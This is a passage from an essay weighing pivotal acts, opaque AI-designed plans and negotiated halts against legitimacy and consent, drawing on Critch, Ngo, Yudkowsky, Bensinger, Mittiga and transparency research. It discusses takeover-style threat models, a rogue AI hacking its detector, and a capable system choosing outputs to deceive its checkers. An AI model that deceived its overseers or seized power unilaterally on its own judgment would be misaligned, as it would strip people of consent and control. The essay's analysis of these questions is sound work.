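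In his complaint about vagueness, Yudkowsky asked whether AI drones would kill the political leaders who opposed the plan, so as to spare civilians. He also asked who would control the drones, and whether everyone was sure that the world dictatorship running the system would stay friendly to its citizens.

Another commenter, who had written at length about hardware security, treated the pulse emitters as a literal proposal. They believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on chemical warheads, so an emitter is effectively a missile with a small explosion. Each false alarm would then launch a missile, which makes the detector's error rate important. If the suspected rogue AI is in China or Russia, would a system based in the United States fire into their territory? A separate exchange was about whether the detector could be hacked. Software that could recognise a rogue AI would have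 to be complicated, complicated software can usually be hacked, and the rogue AI would have every reason to try.

These objections undercut the comparison with pivotal acts. A process carried out by fifty governments could still end with missiles, and until somebody fills in the details, nobody can tell whether it is less frightening than a pivotal act or only less specific. MIRI's draft treaty partly meets Yudkowsky's demand for detail, and readers can see which parts of it are frightening. One practical advantage of an understandable plan is that people raise objections early, while the planner can still change it.

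### A blurred word and a trade-off

Critch's first post originally referred to "legitimate global regulatory efforts". In the comments, AlyssaVance accepted the warning that other people will notice and get angry if a private laboratory tries to stop everyone else from building AI, but disliked the word "legitimate", which suggested a class of global managers using it to attack anything they disapproved of. AlyssaVance gave the example of someone developing a Covid test in 2020. Critics might have claimed that it did not work, that it had bad side effects, that the American drug regulator had not approved it, or that their boss would not let them make it. Calling the test "not legitimate" combines these complaints as if each implied the others. Critch called this the best feedback on the post and changed the phrase to refer to regulatory efforts from "a broader base of consensual actors".

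The same confusion can easily arise in discussions of opaque plans. Someone who calls such a plan illegitimate may mean that it will fail, that it will do harm, that nobody entitled to approve it has done so, or that people will fight it. Any of these could be true without the others. Critch's new wording is clearer, although it is unclear whether "consensual" refers to the consent of governments or of their citizens.

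Vance also proposed replacing the choice between pivotal acts and regulation with a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an enormous aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, and a leader who had somehow gained control of the whole world would need no technical ability. Vance thought neither case plausible. A realistic strategy needs some of both abilities, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch liked this idea, and linked technical ability to doing good unilaterally and political ability to preserving norms of consent.

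On Vance's scale, the halt relies almost entirely on political ability and the opaque plan almost entirely on technical ability, so many other plans could fall between them. Vance advised making potentially dangerous AIs only as powerful as the job requires, just as a phone app should have as few permissions as is practical. An AI system might, for example, design better sensors for detecting hidden data centres. Engineers could test the sensors, voters could understand their purpose, and a treaty that used them would require less trust between the United States and China. Such a plan would provide part of the benefit of a powerful AI without requiring anyone to accept a design that nobody understands.

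What is politically possible can also change quickly. Vance observed that a shock such as Covid does not make politicians smarter but may change their priorities. Vance also observed that people who had already met the regulators and prepared trial designs and factories would have got much faster approval. That is a reason to work out an understandable plan before there is political demand for it.

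The trade-off is a problem for anyone who wants planners to care about legitimacy, because a planner with enough technical ability does not need cooperation. The practical argument therefore gets weaker as the planner becomes more powerful. It works much better against a company with a modest lead and an ambitious plan than against a system that could disable every dangerous project overnight, before anyone could object.

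### How the world treats people who seem to want power

Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) extended the argument beyond pivotal acts to the everyday conduct of people worried about AI risk. Ngo, who was working at OpenAI at the time, described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, gives preference in hiring and grants to people who share its concerns, and tries to keep some research and models from release. Everyone who wants to get anything done does this to some extent, but Ngo thought the AI safety community does it more than most other advocacy groups because it cares more about effectiveness, feels more urgency, and focuses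 more on elites.

Outsiders can't easily tell such behaviour from ordinary self-interest. Ngo argued that the world therefore has strong defences against apparent attempts to gain power, and that these often apply regardless of the stated reasons. Examples included criticism of companies that withheld their models, journalism that treated AI safety as a conspiracy, the question of "whose values" AI systems would have, and a movement in favour of open-source AI. Because people often invent justifications after the fact, it is sensible to judge a policy more by its effect on the balance of power than by the arguments for it. Ngo expected the contest to get harder as more people realised how much power they could gain by controlling AI, because people who are extremely good at winning power struggles would join in.

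Ngo recommended work on legitimacy, such as informing the public and building mechanisms to stop power from becoming too concentrated. Ngo also suggested caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent. In a later addition, Ngo warned against believing that it is your job to ensure that things go well. People who believe this want to control anyone who might spoil their plan. When the attempt backfires, they become more worried and try to gain still more control.

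On Ngo's account, an opaque plan is close to the worst case. The planner has to ask everyone to trust its motives, because the content of the plan cannot reassure them, and the plan's appeal is that it would work without anyone else's help. However, the backlash that Ngo listed fell on people who had explained themselves at length. Critics understood why a company might withhold a model and objected anyway. Explaining a plan does little to win over critics who object more to the planner's power than to not understanding the plan.

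In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Will Aldred suggested another response, getting better at winning power struggles. Aldred admitted this would be uncooperative but thought it worth pursuing to some degree. It is hard to see how everyone would be better off if they all followed this advice, but anyone who expects their opponents to follow it has some reason to do the same.

A more damaging objection came in a later LessWrong review of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, which gave the post a score of zero. The reviewer did not dispute Ngo's facts but thought he had badly underestimated polarisation. In the United States, party loyalty now lines up with so many other social divisions that almost any prominent issue splits the country. Without electoral reform, such as proportional voting, the reviewer expected AI safety to become more polarised as it became more prominent.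 Its advocates need public attention to get laws passed, but that attention would set half the public against them.

If the reviewer is right, understandable plans have a weakness that the practical argument overlooks, because people can only take sides over a plan they have heard of and more or less understood. The record of arms control suggests this problem is serious but not always fatal. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Senators approved the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5, and the New START treaty of 2010 by 71 to 26, only a few votes more than it needed. A halt to AI development would have to get through a Senate at least as divided. An opaque plan might avoid that vote, but it could polarise people too once they learned of it.

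### Whether openness wins support

If the practical argument is right, people who understand a plan should accept it more readily. The experimental evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns much smaller matters.

The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues tested the effects of openness about Covid-19 vaccines in preregistered experiments. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, more than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans. The researchers compared vague messages about a vaccine with open ones that described either its good or bad features. Openness about the bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept it, and it lowered trust and made conspiracy theories more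 appealing.

So a planner who is frank about a plan's drawbacks should expect to lose some support at first but gain trust. That trust matters more if the planner will need it later. Health authorities deal with the same public for decades, and a halt would also depend on years of cooperation, so trust would matter a lot. A plan that a machine carries out once, in a week, needs acceptance (or at least no resistance) straight away, and trust would matter little afterwards. On this evidence, frankness suits the halt better. The planner of an opaque plan would struggle to be frank anyway, since nobody knows its drawbacks. Admitting this might earn some trust but would probably alarm nearly everyone.

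Openness does not always reduce support. In a British experiment with 2,097 participants, detailed information about Covid-19 vaccines, including clinical trial results, did not significantly change people's beliefs about the vaccines' effectiveness, their worries about side effects or their intention to get vaccinated. Experiments on government decisions have also found smaller benefits than advocates of transparency hoped for. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues gave participants invented accounts of how representatives at a school had reached a decision. Openness could make people more willing to accept the procedure, but meeting behind closed doors and carefully justifying the decision afterwards worked about as well. Letting people see the process worked better only when the representatives behaved almost as well as deliberative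 democrats would wish.

This result weakens the view that the public must be able to watch a plan being made, and it favors a halt that diplomats negotiate in private and then explain. It does little for an opaque plan, because the planner cannot give a careful justification. In another 2014 experiment, de Fine Licht found that transparency did less for acceptance in policy areas that trade off human lives and well-being than in areas such as culture and leisure. People may prefer not to look closely at who is harmed by a decision that involves deaths. Plans to end AI risk involve such trade-offs, so the benefit of transparency could be smaller still.

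Publishing something is also different from explaining it. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested this with two invented cases in which an algorithm helped officials, a refused visa and a suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision did more for people's trust than giving access to the algorithm, and some of that trust extended to the human official, though the effects varied between the two cases. Of these experiments, this one comes about the closest to comparing an understandable plan with a published but opaque one, and it favours the understandable plan. But a refused visa is a decision about one person, who naturally wants to know why.

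Maria Cucciniello, Gregory Porumbescu and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found in their review *25 Years of Transparency Research* (2017) that transparency was fairly effective at increasing participation, improving financial management and reducing corruption, but less effective at producing trust and legitimacy. This is nearly the reverse of what would support the practical argument. The findings do give some support to a related claim, that outsiders who can see what is going on catch mistakes and misconduct, which would be valuable in any plan that runs for years.

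### Fair procedures and welcome results

Perhaps people want a fair say more than they want information. The psychologist Tom Tyler defended a version of this view in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), based on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, 804 of whom were interviewed again a year later. People who thought the authorities were legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law, and their view of the authorities mattered more than whether they expected to get caught. Fair treatment by the police and courts made people more likely to consider them legitimate. The study relied on people's own reports, mostly about minor offences such as speeding, and could not fully establish cause and effect.

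Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) challenged this tradition in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. They ran many experiments, in invented scenarios and real settings, and confirmed that people are more willing to accept decisions they consider fairly made. But their willingness depended far more on whether they liked the outcome. They concluded that democratic governments can do little to win acceptance for a policy by improving the procedure.

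This may be the most troublesome finding for plans to end AI risk. A halt has visible drawbacks, such as slower medical progress and lower profits for chip companies, while its benefit is the absence of a disaster that many people never expected. An opaque plan that left daily life untouched might be more popular, even if its planner had been high-handed. But the finding also counts against the planner if the plan turns out to have unpleasant effects, because people will then have neither a result they like nor a procedure they respect.

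*Institutions and Behavior*, a 2010 experiment by the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, is more encouraging because it measured what people did rather than what they told an interviewer. Participants played a game in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if all cooperate. They then voted on whether to introduce a penalty for cheating. A computer decided at random whether to respect the vote and, if not, whether to impose the penalty. The same penalty produced more cooperation when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. The design also let the researchers allow for the possibility that groups that vote for penalties are more cooperative to begin with.

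This is good evidence that choosing a rule can make people more likely to follow it, at least among students playing for small sums. It supports preferring a halt the parties have negotiated to the same halt imposed from above. But the players understood the penalty in both cases, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if people voted for a rule they did not understand.

### Trust and the course of the pandemic

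Covid-19 is the best recent test of whether trust helps countries get through a disaster. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky et al., 2022) compared infection and death rates in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. Experts' earlier ratings of countries' pandemic preparedness did not predict how well those countries did. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections and, among middle-income and high-income countries, vaccinated more people.

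The researchers estimated that if every country had matched Denmark's level of trust in government, the world would have had about 13% fewer infections, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 18%. If every country had matched Denmark's level of trust between people, the reduction would have been about 40%, with a range of 24% to 51%. These estimates hold only if trust caused the difference, and the researchers called their analysis exploratory. Countries with high trust tend to be well run in other ways, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of trust by comparing countries.

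Even with that caveat, the study gives the practical argument its strongest support, because it suggests that public cooperation can matter more than a technically excellent plan. But people can trust those who carry out a plan without understanding it, and few Danes could have explained an epidemiological model. Trust in other people, which even a clear plan cannot build quickly, also mattered more than trust in government.

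### What carries over to rival states

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who already live under the authority in question and cannot fight it. Someone who distrusts the health service can refuse an injection, but a government that distrusts a foreign planner can move its data centres underground, speed up its own AI programme or threaten war. So distrust probably produces stronger resistance between states than within them.

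The claim that legitimacy helps a plan succeed is probably the weaker half of the argument. States sometimes keep agreements because they think them fair, but they mostly look at their interests and at whether they can catch each other cheating. An American laboratory's openness will not persuade China to stop training large models. China could stop without thinking the laboratory legitimate, provided that it could verify, for example by inspection, that American companies had stopped too.

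Israel's 1981 air strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor shows how imposing safety on a rival can go wrong. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argued in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb without firmly committing to build one, and that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and much more determined weapons programme. But Israel also bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. People understood both attacks, so these cases are better evidence about using force than about plans that people don't understand.

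A plan that outsiders cannot understand may also provoke an attack. Rivals who discover that someone is about to release software and devices of unknown effect cannot tell whether the aim is to prevent extinction or to conquer them, and a cautious general will assume the worst. If they strike first, even a harmless plan may fail. An understandable plan lets rivals check whether it would leave them at the planner's mercy.

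However, that benefit comes from their experts understanding the plan. A few hundred scientists and intelligence officers in Washington, Beijing and a handful of other capitals would be enough, even if the public didn't understand it. Public understanding matters separately because a halt would have to survive changes of government. If voters never understood or cared about a treaty, few of them will complain when a new president leaves it. This is hardly a concern for an opaque plan that works once and for all.

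Understanding a plan also helps people fix it when something goes wrong. If a country cheats on a halt, inspectors can report it and governments can tighten the limits. If an opaque plan has a strange effect halfway through, nobody can tell whether it is a fault or a necessary step. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a smaller version of this problem in automated factories, where operators have to take over when the machinery fails, but automation deprives them of the practice and understanding they need. People could ask the AI system that designed the plan what was happening, which would help if the system itself was not at fault.

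### Whether the forecast already includes the resistance

Suppose an AI system gives its opaque plan a 90% chance of success, and a halt has a 60% chance with everything taken into account. If the 90% assumes that nobody interferes, and there is a 40% chance that somebody wrecks the plan, its actual chance is 54%, which is lower than the halt's. But a competent forecaster would already have allowed for resistance from frightened rivals and angry voters. If the 90% already includes that resistance, subtracting more for backlash counts it twice.

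The practical argument can still cast doubt on the forecast. The system's record on other questions may be excellent, but there is no record of how eight billion people and several nuclear powers react to a plan like this one, so their reaction is the part of the forecast that deserves the least confidence. The planner's optimism can't make up for that missing record, particularly when several groups could act and the most optimistic is likely to go first. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

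Critch's harms of intention are different because they mostly happen before the system makes any forecast. By then competitors have spent years racing and mistrusting each other, whether or not anyone uses the plan. These harms are a strong reason not to set out to obtain such a plan in secret, but a much weaker reason to refuse one that already exists.

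## The argument that legitimacy can wait when catastrophe is near

Explaining a plan to the public and getting permission for it both take time. Someone who believes a careless group is about to build a fatal AI can agree that consent matters and cooperation helps, but still think a planner should act first and answer for it afterwards.

The best premises for this view come from Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that the first very powerful AI will kill everyone. He wrote it to explain why alignment is so hard, though, and did not discuss legitimacy. In MIRI's revised version, Yudkowsky often replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use", but the reasoning is the same.

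### The case from *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky thinks humanity has to solve the problem within a time limit. He estimates that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five more groups will be able to do so. If all the powerful groups held back, they would only postpone the danger, because weaker groups would catch up unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. In 2022 he seemed to think such a halt was out of reach, but his institute now campaigns for a treaty with much the same aim.

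A careful group cannot avoid the problem by building an AI too weak to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop anyone else from building something worse. People have looked for an action a harmless AI could take that would stop every other project, but he says they have found none, and he sees no reason why one should exist. Stopping everyone else takes a lot of power, because the people who don't want to stop are about as capable as those trying to stop them, and an AI with that much power is not harmless.

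Yudkowsky also does not think that people could check what such an AI proposed. It would consider options they would never think of. Its proposals would act on the real world, which nobody fully understands, so people could not tell from reading a proposal whether its results would be good. And any plan that people could not have made themselves must rely on something the AI knows and they don't. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody in the thirteenth century, who could study the whole design and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

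If all this is right, people cannot check any plan strong enough to end the danger, and if a planner waits for the public to understand such a plan, a rival will finish first.

The claim about checking is the weakest part. People can often understand things they could never have invented, as students do when they follow a famous proof. The visitor from the thirteenth century could learn why the air comes out cold after a few years of studying physics. So whether a plan is opaque depends partly on how long people have to study it, and a ten-year halt might make some opaque plans understandable. AI-designed sensors for policing a treaty would be another way around the problem, though Yudkowsky would probably reply that such help is too weak. That may be true, but he supports it mainly with the failure of past searches and a general argument about power, and neither rules out combining AI-designed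 tools with political agreement.

Yudkowsky's points about checking are also a reason to distrust an opaque plan. He lists them among the ways humanity is likely to die, and he warns that a capable system could choose its visible outputs to deceive people. An AI trying to kill everyone could produce a design that looked as promising as a good one. An opaque plan is therefore worth carrying out only if people already have good reason to trust the system that made it, and he does not expect anyone to have such a reason on the present course.

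### The billion-death threshold

Yudkowsky would accept a plan in which a powerful AGI carried out some feat of engineering that ended the danger, as long as the chance of killing more than a billion people was less than 50%. He adds that smaller chances of killing fewer people would be "a nice luxury", by which he means a lower death toll, not consent or legitimacy.

He set this standard while explaining how little he was asking of alignment researchers. Some readers thought he wanted an AI that shared human values perfectly, and he replied that he would settle for any survivors at all. He also thought a team able to meet this standard could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort, because nearly all the difficulty is in making extinction less than certain.

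The standard allows an almost even chance of a disaster that kills at least one person in eight, and perhaps everyone. That would be monstrous if the danger were modest, and it makes sense only because Yudkowsky expects everyone to die otherwise. If he is right, each person alive has a better chance of surviving with the plan than without it, and would have good reason to agree if asked, but someone who put the danger at 10% could reasonably refuse.

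People also misread what he says about burning all the GPUs. He explicitly does not advocate it, and uses it to show roughly how powerful an action would have to be. Nanomachines that hunted down every GPU would have to work in a very complicated environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He thinks every action known to be sufficient lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without being dismissed, so he picked an example he could disown. But he admits that he can disown it only because it is slightly more than the job requires, and writes that if it were the minimum, it would be the correct answer. He does not address who would have the right to take such an action.

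### Two senses of "safer"

Rob Bensinger came closer to arguing that procedure should give way to urgency. Critch had written in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that spreading the work over many institutions is safer than having one institution do it all. Bensinger replied that "safer" can mean that a policy is less likely to cause a bad outcome, or that a bad outcome is less likely to follow it. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators kept many tests off the market. This was safer in that an unapproved test could not harm anyone, but Bensinger thought the lack of testing did much more harm. If everybody renounced pivotal acts, humanity might likewise be safer from the groups that would have attempted one, but not from other groups.

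Bensinger's other reply was about delay. He expected that some group would eventually work out how to build AGI, and that an AGI would destroy the world within a few years unless something prevented it. He also expected careful groups to be much slower than careless ones. Each extra hurdle would then make the careful group more likely to finish too late, or to skimp on safety for lack of time. He welcomed peaceful ways of slowing the whole field down, but objected to slowing the careful group once it was building and deploying its AGI. He also worried that a plan with many steps and participants is harder to analyse, so people are less likely to notice its flaws.

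Bensinger's objection is a good answer to anyone who thinks that adding participants always reduces risk. But he was objecting to unnecessary steps, and a step that catches a fatal mistake is necessary. The time available for consultation also depends on how far ahead the careful group is. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, so a lead of a year would leave plenty of time for a vote, but a lead of a weekend would not.

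Bensinger suggested a gentler pivotal act than burning GPUs. An AGI would help build whole-brain emulations, computer simulations of particular human brains detailed enough to think as those people do. Thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers could then monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This plan is easy to understand in outline and would destroy much less property. But whoever ran the copies would have a more powerful intelligence service than any in history, so it would matter even more who authorised them.

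In another exchange, Bensinger said that a fire department is not a government and should sometimes put out the fire first and ask for everyone's input later. He thought governments could still be involved, and he was talking only about preventing extinction, not about ending cancer or hunger. His opponent had more faith in governments, citing the small number of countries with nuclear weapons, but said they would be much more open to dramatic pivotal acts if a laboratory were about to invent an AGI that could destroy the world. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how near the catastrophe was.

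### Walzer and the supreme emergency

Urgency could excuse a planner in two ways. Survival might outweigh legitimacy, in which case a planner who acts without the right to do so still wrongs people, but for a good enough reason. Or keeping people alive might be part of what makes power rightful, in which case the planner may not have wronged them at all.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer defended an exception of the outweighing kind in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that soldiers must not deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase Winston Churchill had used in 1939 when he wanted to violate Norway's neutrality. The danger must be both imminent and exceptionally terrible, such as the enslavement or massacre of a whole people, so imminent defeat in an ordinary war does not qualify.

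Walzer's main example was the British bombing of German cities. In 1940 Britain faced a Nazi victory with no other great power fighting beside it. Bombers were almost the only weapon that could reach Germany, and at night they were too inaccurate to hit much that was smaller than a city. Walzer thought bombing cities might have been defensible then, but not after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war. Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that. He also held that leaders who, in a real emergency, break the rule against attacking civilians are still guilty of something, even though they were right to break it.

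Extinction meets Walzer's condition about the kind of danger. It is much harder to say whether the danger is imminent. Anyone in 1940 could see the German army across the Channel, but informed people still disagree by decades about when AI might be able to kill everyone. If the danger is imminent, Walzer's reasoning gives the planner a lot of room, since it permits even the deliberate killing of civilians, which is surely worse than acting without permission. However, his exception is for leaders acting for a political community, such as Churchill's government, which answered to an elected parliament. It does little to justify a private company that has appointed itself to make emergency decisions for humanity.

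### Safety as part of legitimacy

Bernard Williams, the critic of Government House utilitarianism, gave safety a more basic role. In an essay published in 2005, after his death, he called securing order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation the "first" political question, because a society has to solve it before it can solve any other. Thomas Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* (1651) just after the English Civil War, thought that a ruler who could keep people safe needed no further justification. Williams disagreed, because a state that keeps order by terrorising people has become part of the problem it was supposed to solve. He thought rulers must be able to explain to each person under them how their power differs from that kind of terror.

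Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, developed this into a theory with two levels. Foundational legitimacy depends on a government keeping people safe and being able to continue doing so. This includes securing food, water and shelter, preventing avoidable catastrophes and defending the country. Contingent legitimacy depends on using power in ways that people can accept, which now usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. Mittiga calls it contingent because the standards change. In the seventeenth century Robert Filmer defended kings by tracing their authority back to Adam, an argument few people would find persuasive today.

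Most of the time a government can meet both sets of standards. Mittiga argues that when the two conflict in an emergency, safety should come first, because people must survive before they can live well. Democracies already act on this idea. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during the American Civil War, and many democracies postponed elections and restricted movement during the Covid-19 pandemic. People often accepted such measures without concluding that the government had lost its right to rule. Mittiga intends the argument as a warning, not as praise for authoritarian rule, and says that anyone who dislikes the conclusion should work to prevent emergencies that only authoritarian power can solve.

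Mittiga distinguishes two kinds of emergency in writing about climate change, and the distinction fits AI risk even better. In an "emergency of effects", the harm is already happening. In an "emergency of action", the chance to prevent the harm is about to disappear, even if little has happened yet. If Yudkowsky is right, AI is an emergency of action, and an emergency of effects would come too late to act on because everyone would be dead by then.

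The theory also makes inaction look worse. Mittiga concludes that a government which does too little about climate change is illegitimate, however democratic it is. By the same reasoning, a government that let companies race towards a fatal AI could not defend its legitimacy by pointing to its election. This adds to Häggström's complaint that nobody consented to the race, because even a race that voters had approved could deprive a government of its foundational legitimacy.

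But ending the danger does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. Mittiga treats safety in normal conditions as necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. The article cites a scene from the television version of *The Handmaid's Tale* in which a commander of a brutal theocracy boasts that it has cut carbon emissions by 78% in three years. Mittiga comments that no environmental policy could legitimise a regime that enslaves women. A company that carried out a pivotal act after governments had failed might fairly say that those governments had lost their right to rule, but it would still need another argument to show that the right had passed to the company.

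Mittiga adds that a legitimate government must not itself be the source of the threat. In 2019 the Chilean government sent militarised police against students protesting over a rise in metro fares, then declared martial law when the protests grew. Mittiga denies that this was legitimate, because the government had caused most of the danger and could have calmed the situation peacefully. The theory is therefore hard to combine with Yudkowsky's threshold. Somebody who thinks survival outweighs legitimacy can accept a plan that might kill a billion people if the alternative is worse, but anyone who thinks power is rightful because it protects people has to explain what the plan offers those it might kill.

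### Who decides how much danger is acceptable

In a review of Mittiga's later book on the same theme, *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, the philosopher Matthias Brinkmann (2025) accepts that ordinary morality stops applying when people can survive only by denying others what they need. But he doubts that safety and acceptability are separate. Every society lives with some crime, unrest and other risks, and how much of this is tolerable is a political question for its citizens. If so, a planner cannot establish that foundational legitimacy is at stake without relying on a judgement that belongs to contingent legitimacy.

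Brinkmann's objection is more damaging than it may look, because people disagree about how likely extinction is and what chance of it they would accept in return for cures and wealth. If extinction were certain, the planner could skip the question of what risk people would accept, since hardly anyone finds certain extinction acceptable. Aaronson's 2% is one answer to that question, and there is no reason a planner's answer should count for more than a voter's. Insisting that safety comes first does not help decide when a society is unsafe.

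Brinkmann also considers threats that are bad but not total. A patient who will soon die without changing their habits should change them, but a patient who faces a somewhat worse life may reasonably keep some pleasures. An AI that might kill everyone is like the threat to the first patient, and in that respect Mittiga's argument is stronger for AI than for climate change. The argument would be much weaker for threats such as mass unemployment or a surge in computer crime, and a planner might be tempted to describe these as steps on the way to extinction.

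Another objection is that Mittiga's formula seems to make governments illegitimate when they are unable to protect their people. Bangladesh, for example, did little to cause climate change but may be unable to protect its people from it. AI would extend this strange result to nearly every country. Denmark cannot prevent a laboratory in California or Shanghai from building a superintelligence, but it would be odd to conclude that the Danish government has no right to collect taxes.

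Mittiga asks who decides that there is an emergency. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, and complained that liberal democracies had nobody to make that decision. Mittiga answers that virtually every state has legal provisions for emergencies. There are fewer such provisions for the world as a whole. The UN Security Council can declare a threat to peace and order countries to act on it, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and most of the leading AI companies are based in one or the other.

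### Whether a slow danger is an emergency

In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025), the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar and the China specialist Jeremy Wallace sharply criticize Mittiga. (Nomi Lazar is a different person from Seth Lazar, who argued that the powerful owe the public explanations.) Lazar and Wallace argue that emergency powers exist to fill gaps, and are justified only when a danger is so urgent, sudden and temporary that there is no time to make ordinary laws. Climate change is urgent, but it has been coming for decades. They argue that people who want emergency powers to deal with it believe democracy will not act, rather than that it cannot, and that this amounts to rejecting democracy.

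In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) replied with an example. Suppose scientists find an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century, and only huge international efforts, starting now and lasting for decades, could avert the disaster. The danger is neither sudden nor temporary, but Mittiga thinks it is plainly an emergency and could justify special legal powers.

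It is hard to deny that a government should deflect an approaching asteroid even without public support. Astronomers anywhere can track the asteroid and check each other's calculations, so nobody could seriously dispute the danger. There is no comparable way to calculate when an AI will be able to kill everyone, or whether it will want to. The public might therefore be right not to act, which makes the case for overriding it much weaker.

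The two sides also argued over whether democracies deal with climate change better than authoritarian states. Nomi Lazar and Wallace claimed that they do, and that research cited in Mittiga's own article showed it. Mittiga replied that there was little strong evidence either way and denied having said that authoritarian states had succeeded. That denial is a little too strong, since the 2021 article credited various authoritarian regimes with stringent climate policies. The two sides ended up closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *A Reply to Our Critics*, said that they did not endorse existing institutions as they stand, and Mittiga's preferred remedy was citizens' assemblies with legal authority, ideally with members chosen by lot.

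On Nomi Lazar and Wallace's test, AI risk is not yet an emergency. People have warned about it for years, legislatures could pass laws against it, and President Trump's refusal to slow AI development is a case of "will not". That could change within days, for example if a government learned that a company was about to switch on a system that its own staff thought uncontrollable. The danger would then be sudden, and even Mittiga's critics would allow officials to act first. The test would therefore permit a raid on a data centre in such an emergency, but not a pivotal act that someone had planned for years in case politicians failed to act.

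### Powers that outlast the emergency

Governments are often slow to give emergency powers back. The United States declared an emergency over terrorism in 2001, and twenty years later Mittiga cited it as one that had never ended. In Germany's Weimar Republic, exasperated leaders repeatedly used presidential decrees to bypass a deadlocked parliament. Nomi Lazar and Wallace argue that this made rule by decree seem normal and left the power there for anyone to use, so there was less to stop Hitler in February 1933, when the Reichstag burned and a decree suspended basic liberties the next day.

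AI makes the problem worse because the danger has no natural end. Wars and pandemics end, but if the computing power needed to build a fatal AI keeps falling, someone has to keep preventing people from building one, perhaps for as long as computers exist. Bensinger accepted that a pivotal act would have failed if it merely delayed disaster, and that success would mean an indefinite pause. So a planner who postpones legitimacy until the emergency is over may be postponing it forever. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, urged in 2022 that whoever ended the danger should avoid leaving their "fingerprints" on the future and should let humanity decide the rest. That is a decent principle, but the planner would still control the means of preventing dangerous AI.

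Asking for consent afterwards would exclude anyone the plan had killed. Williams held that people's acceptance of power does not count if the power itself produced it. An AI-designed publicity campaign could produce such acceptance, so the survivors' approval would prove little unless someone independent ran the vote and the planner had stayed out of the campaign.

### Whether urgency excuses secrecy or opacity

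Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a real emergency can justify moving fast and using force. Nomi Lazar and Wallace think democratic deliberation continues in an emergency, but in a different order. Officials must still give reasons, though they act first and legislatures and courts review the action afterwards.

Nomi Lazar had made the same point about the Canadian province of Alberta. In the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Q&A with Professor Nomi Claire Lazar* (2023), she criticised a law that let the provincial government declare an emergency based on its own opinion and take whatever measures it thought necessary, without justifying either. The government could conscript workers, seize or destroy property, and jail people who refused to comply, and the law protected anyone who enforced the measures in good faith. In her view, different kinds of abuse of emergency powers have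 the same remedies: giving reasons, objective standards, oversight and accountability. Officials can still act quickly under these requirements, but they must know what they are doing and be able to explain it to other people.

The same is true of Bensinger's fire department. Firefighters can break down a door without asking because the public gave them that job in advance, anyone can see what they are doing, and there can be an inquiry if they flood the wrong house. A stranger who released an unknown gas into a burning building on a computer's advice could not claim the same permission just because the fire was real.

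Some secrecy is still justified under this comparison. A government planning to seize a rogue laboratory's chips could keep the date secret and explain everything the next morning. But the justification lasts only while disclosure would spoil the operation, so a secret programme that ran for years, led by people who never meant to explain it, would need a different defence.

An opaque plan cannot be explained after the emergency any more than before it. Mittiga proposes that emergency measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and be proportionate, meaning that they go no further than the danger requires. People could judge whether an opaque plan was necessary by comparing it with the alternatives, and could roughly estimate its chances from the AI system's record. They could not judge whether it was proportionate, because nobody knows everything it would do. Afterwards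 they could see whether they had survived and how they were living, but by then it might be too late to undo anything.

Time pressure does not do much to excuse opacity, either. A shortage of time justifies cutting a debate short if more people would die during a longer one. But if no human can follow a design, another six months of debate would not make the public understand it. Urgency matters mainly because it can rule out the alternatives, such as negotiating a halt or studying the design for ten years. If it ruled them all out, Mittiga's principle that living comes before living well would favour the opaque plan, even though that plan fails the test of proportionality. The planner would then be relying on the claim that nothing else could work, which other people can check because they understand the alternatives.

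## The argument that people can authorise a plan without understanding it

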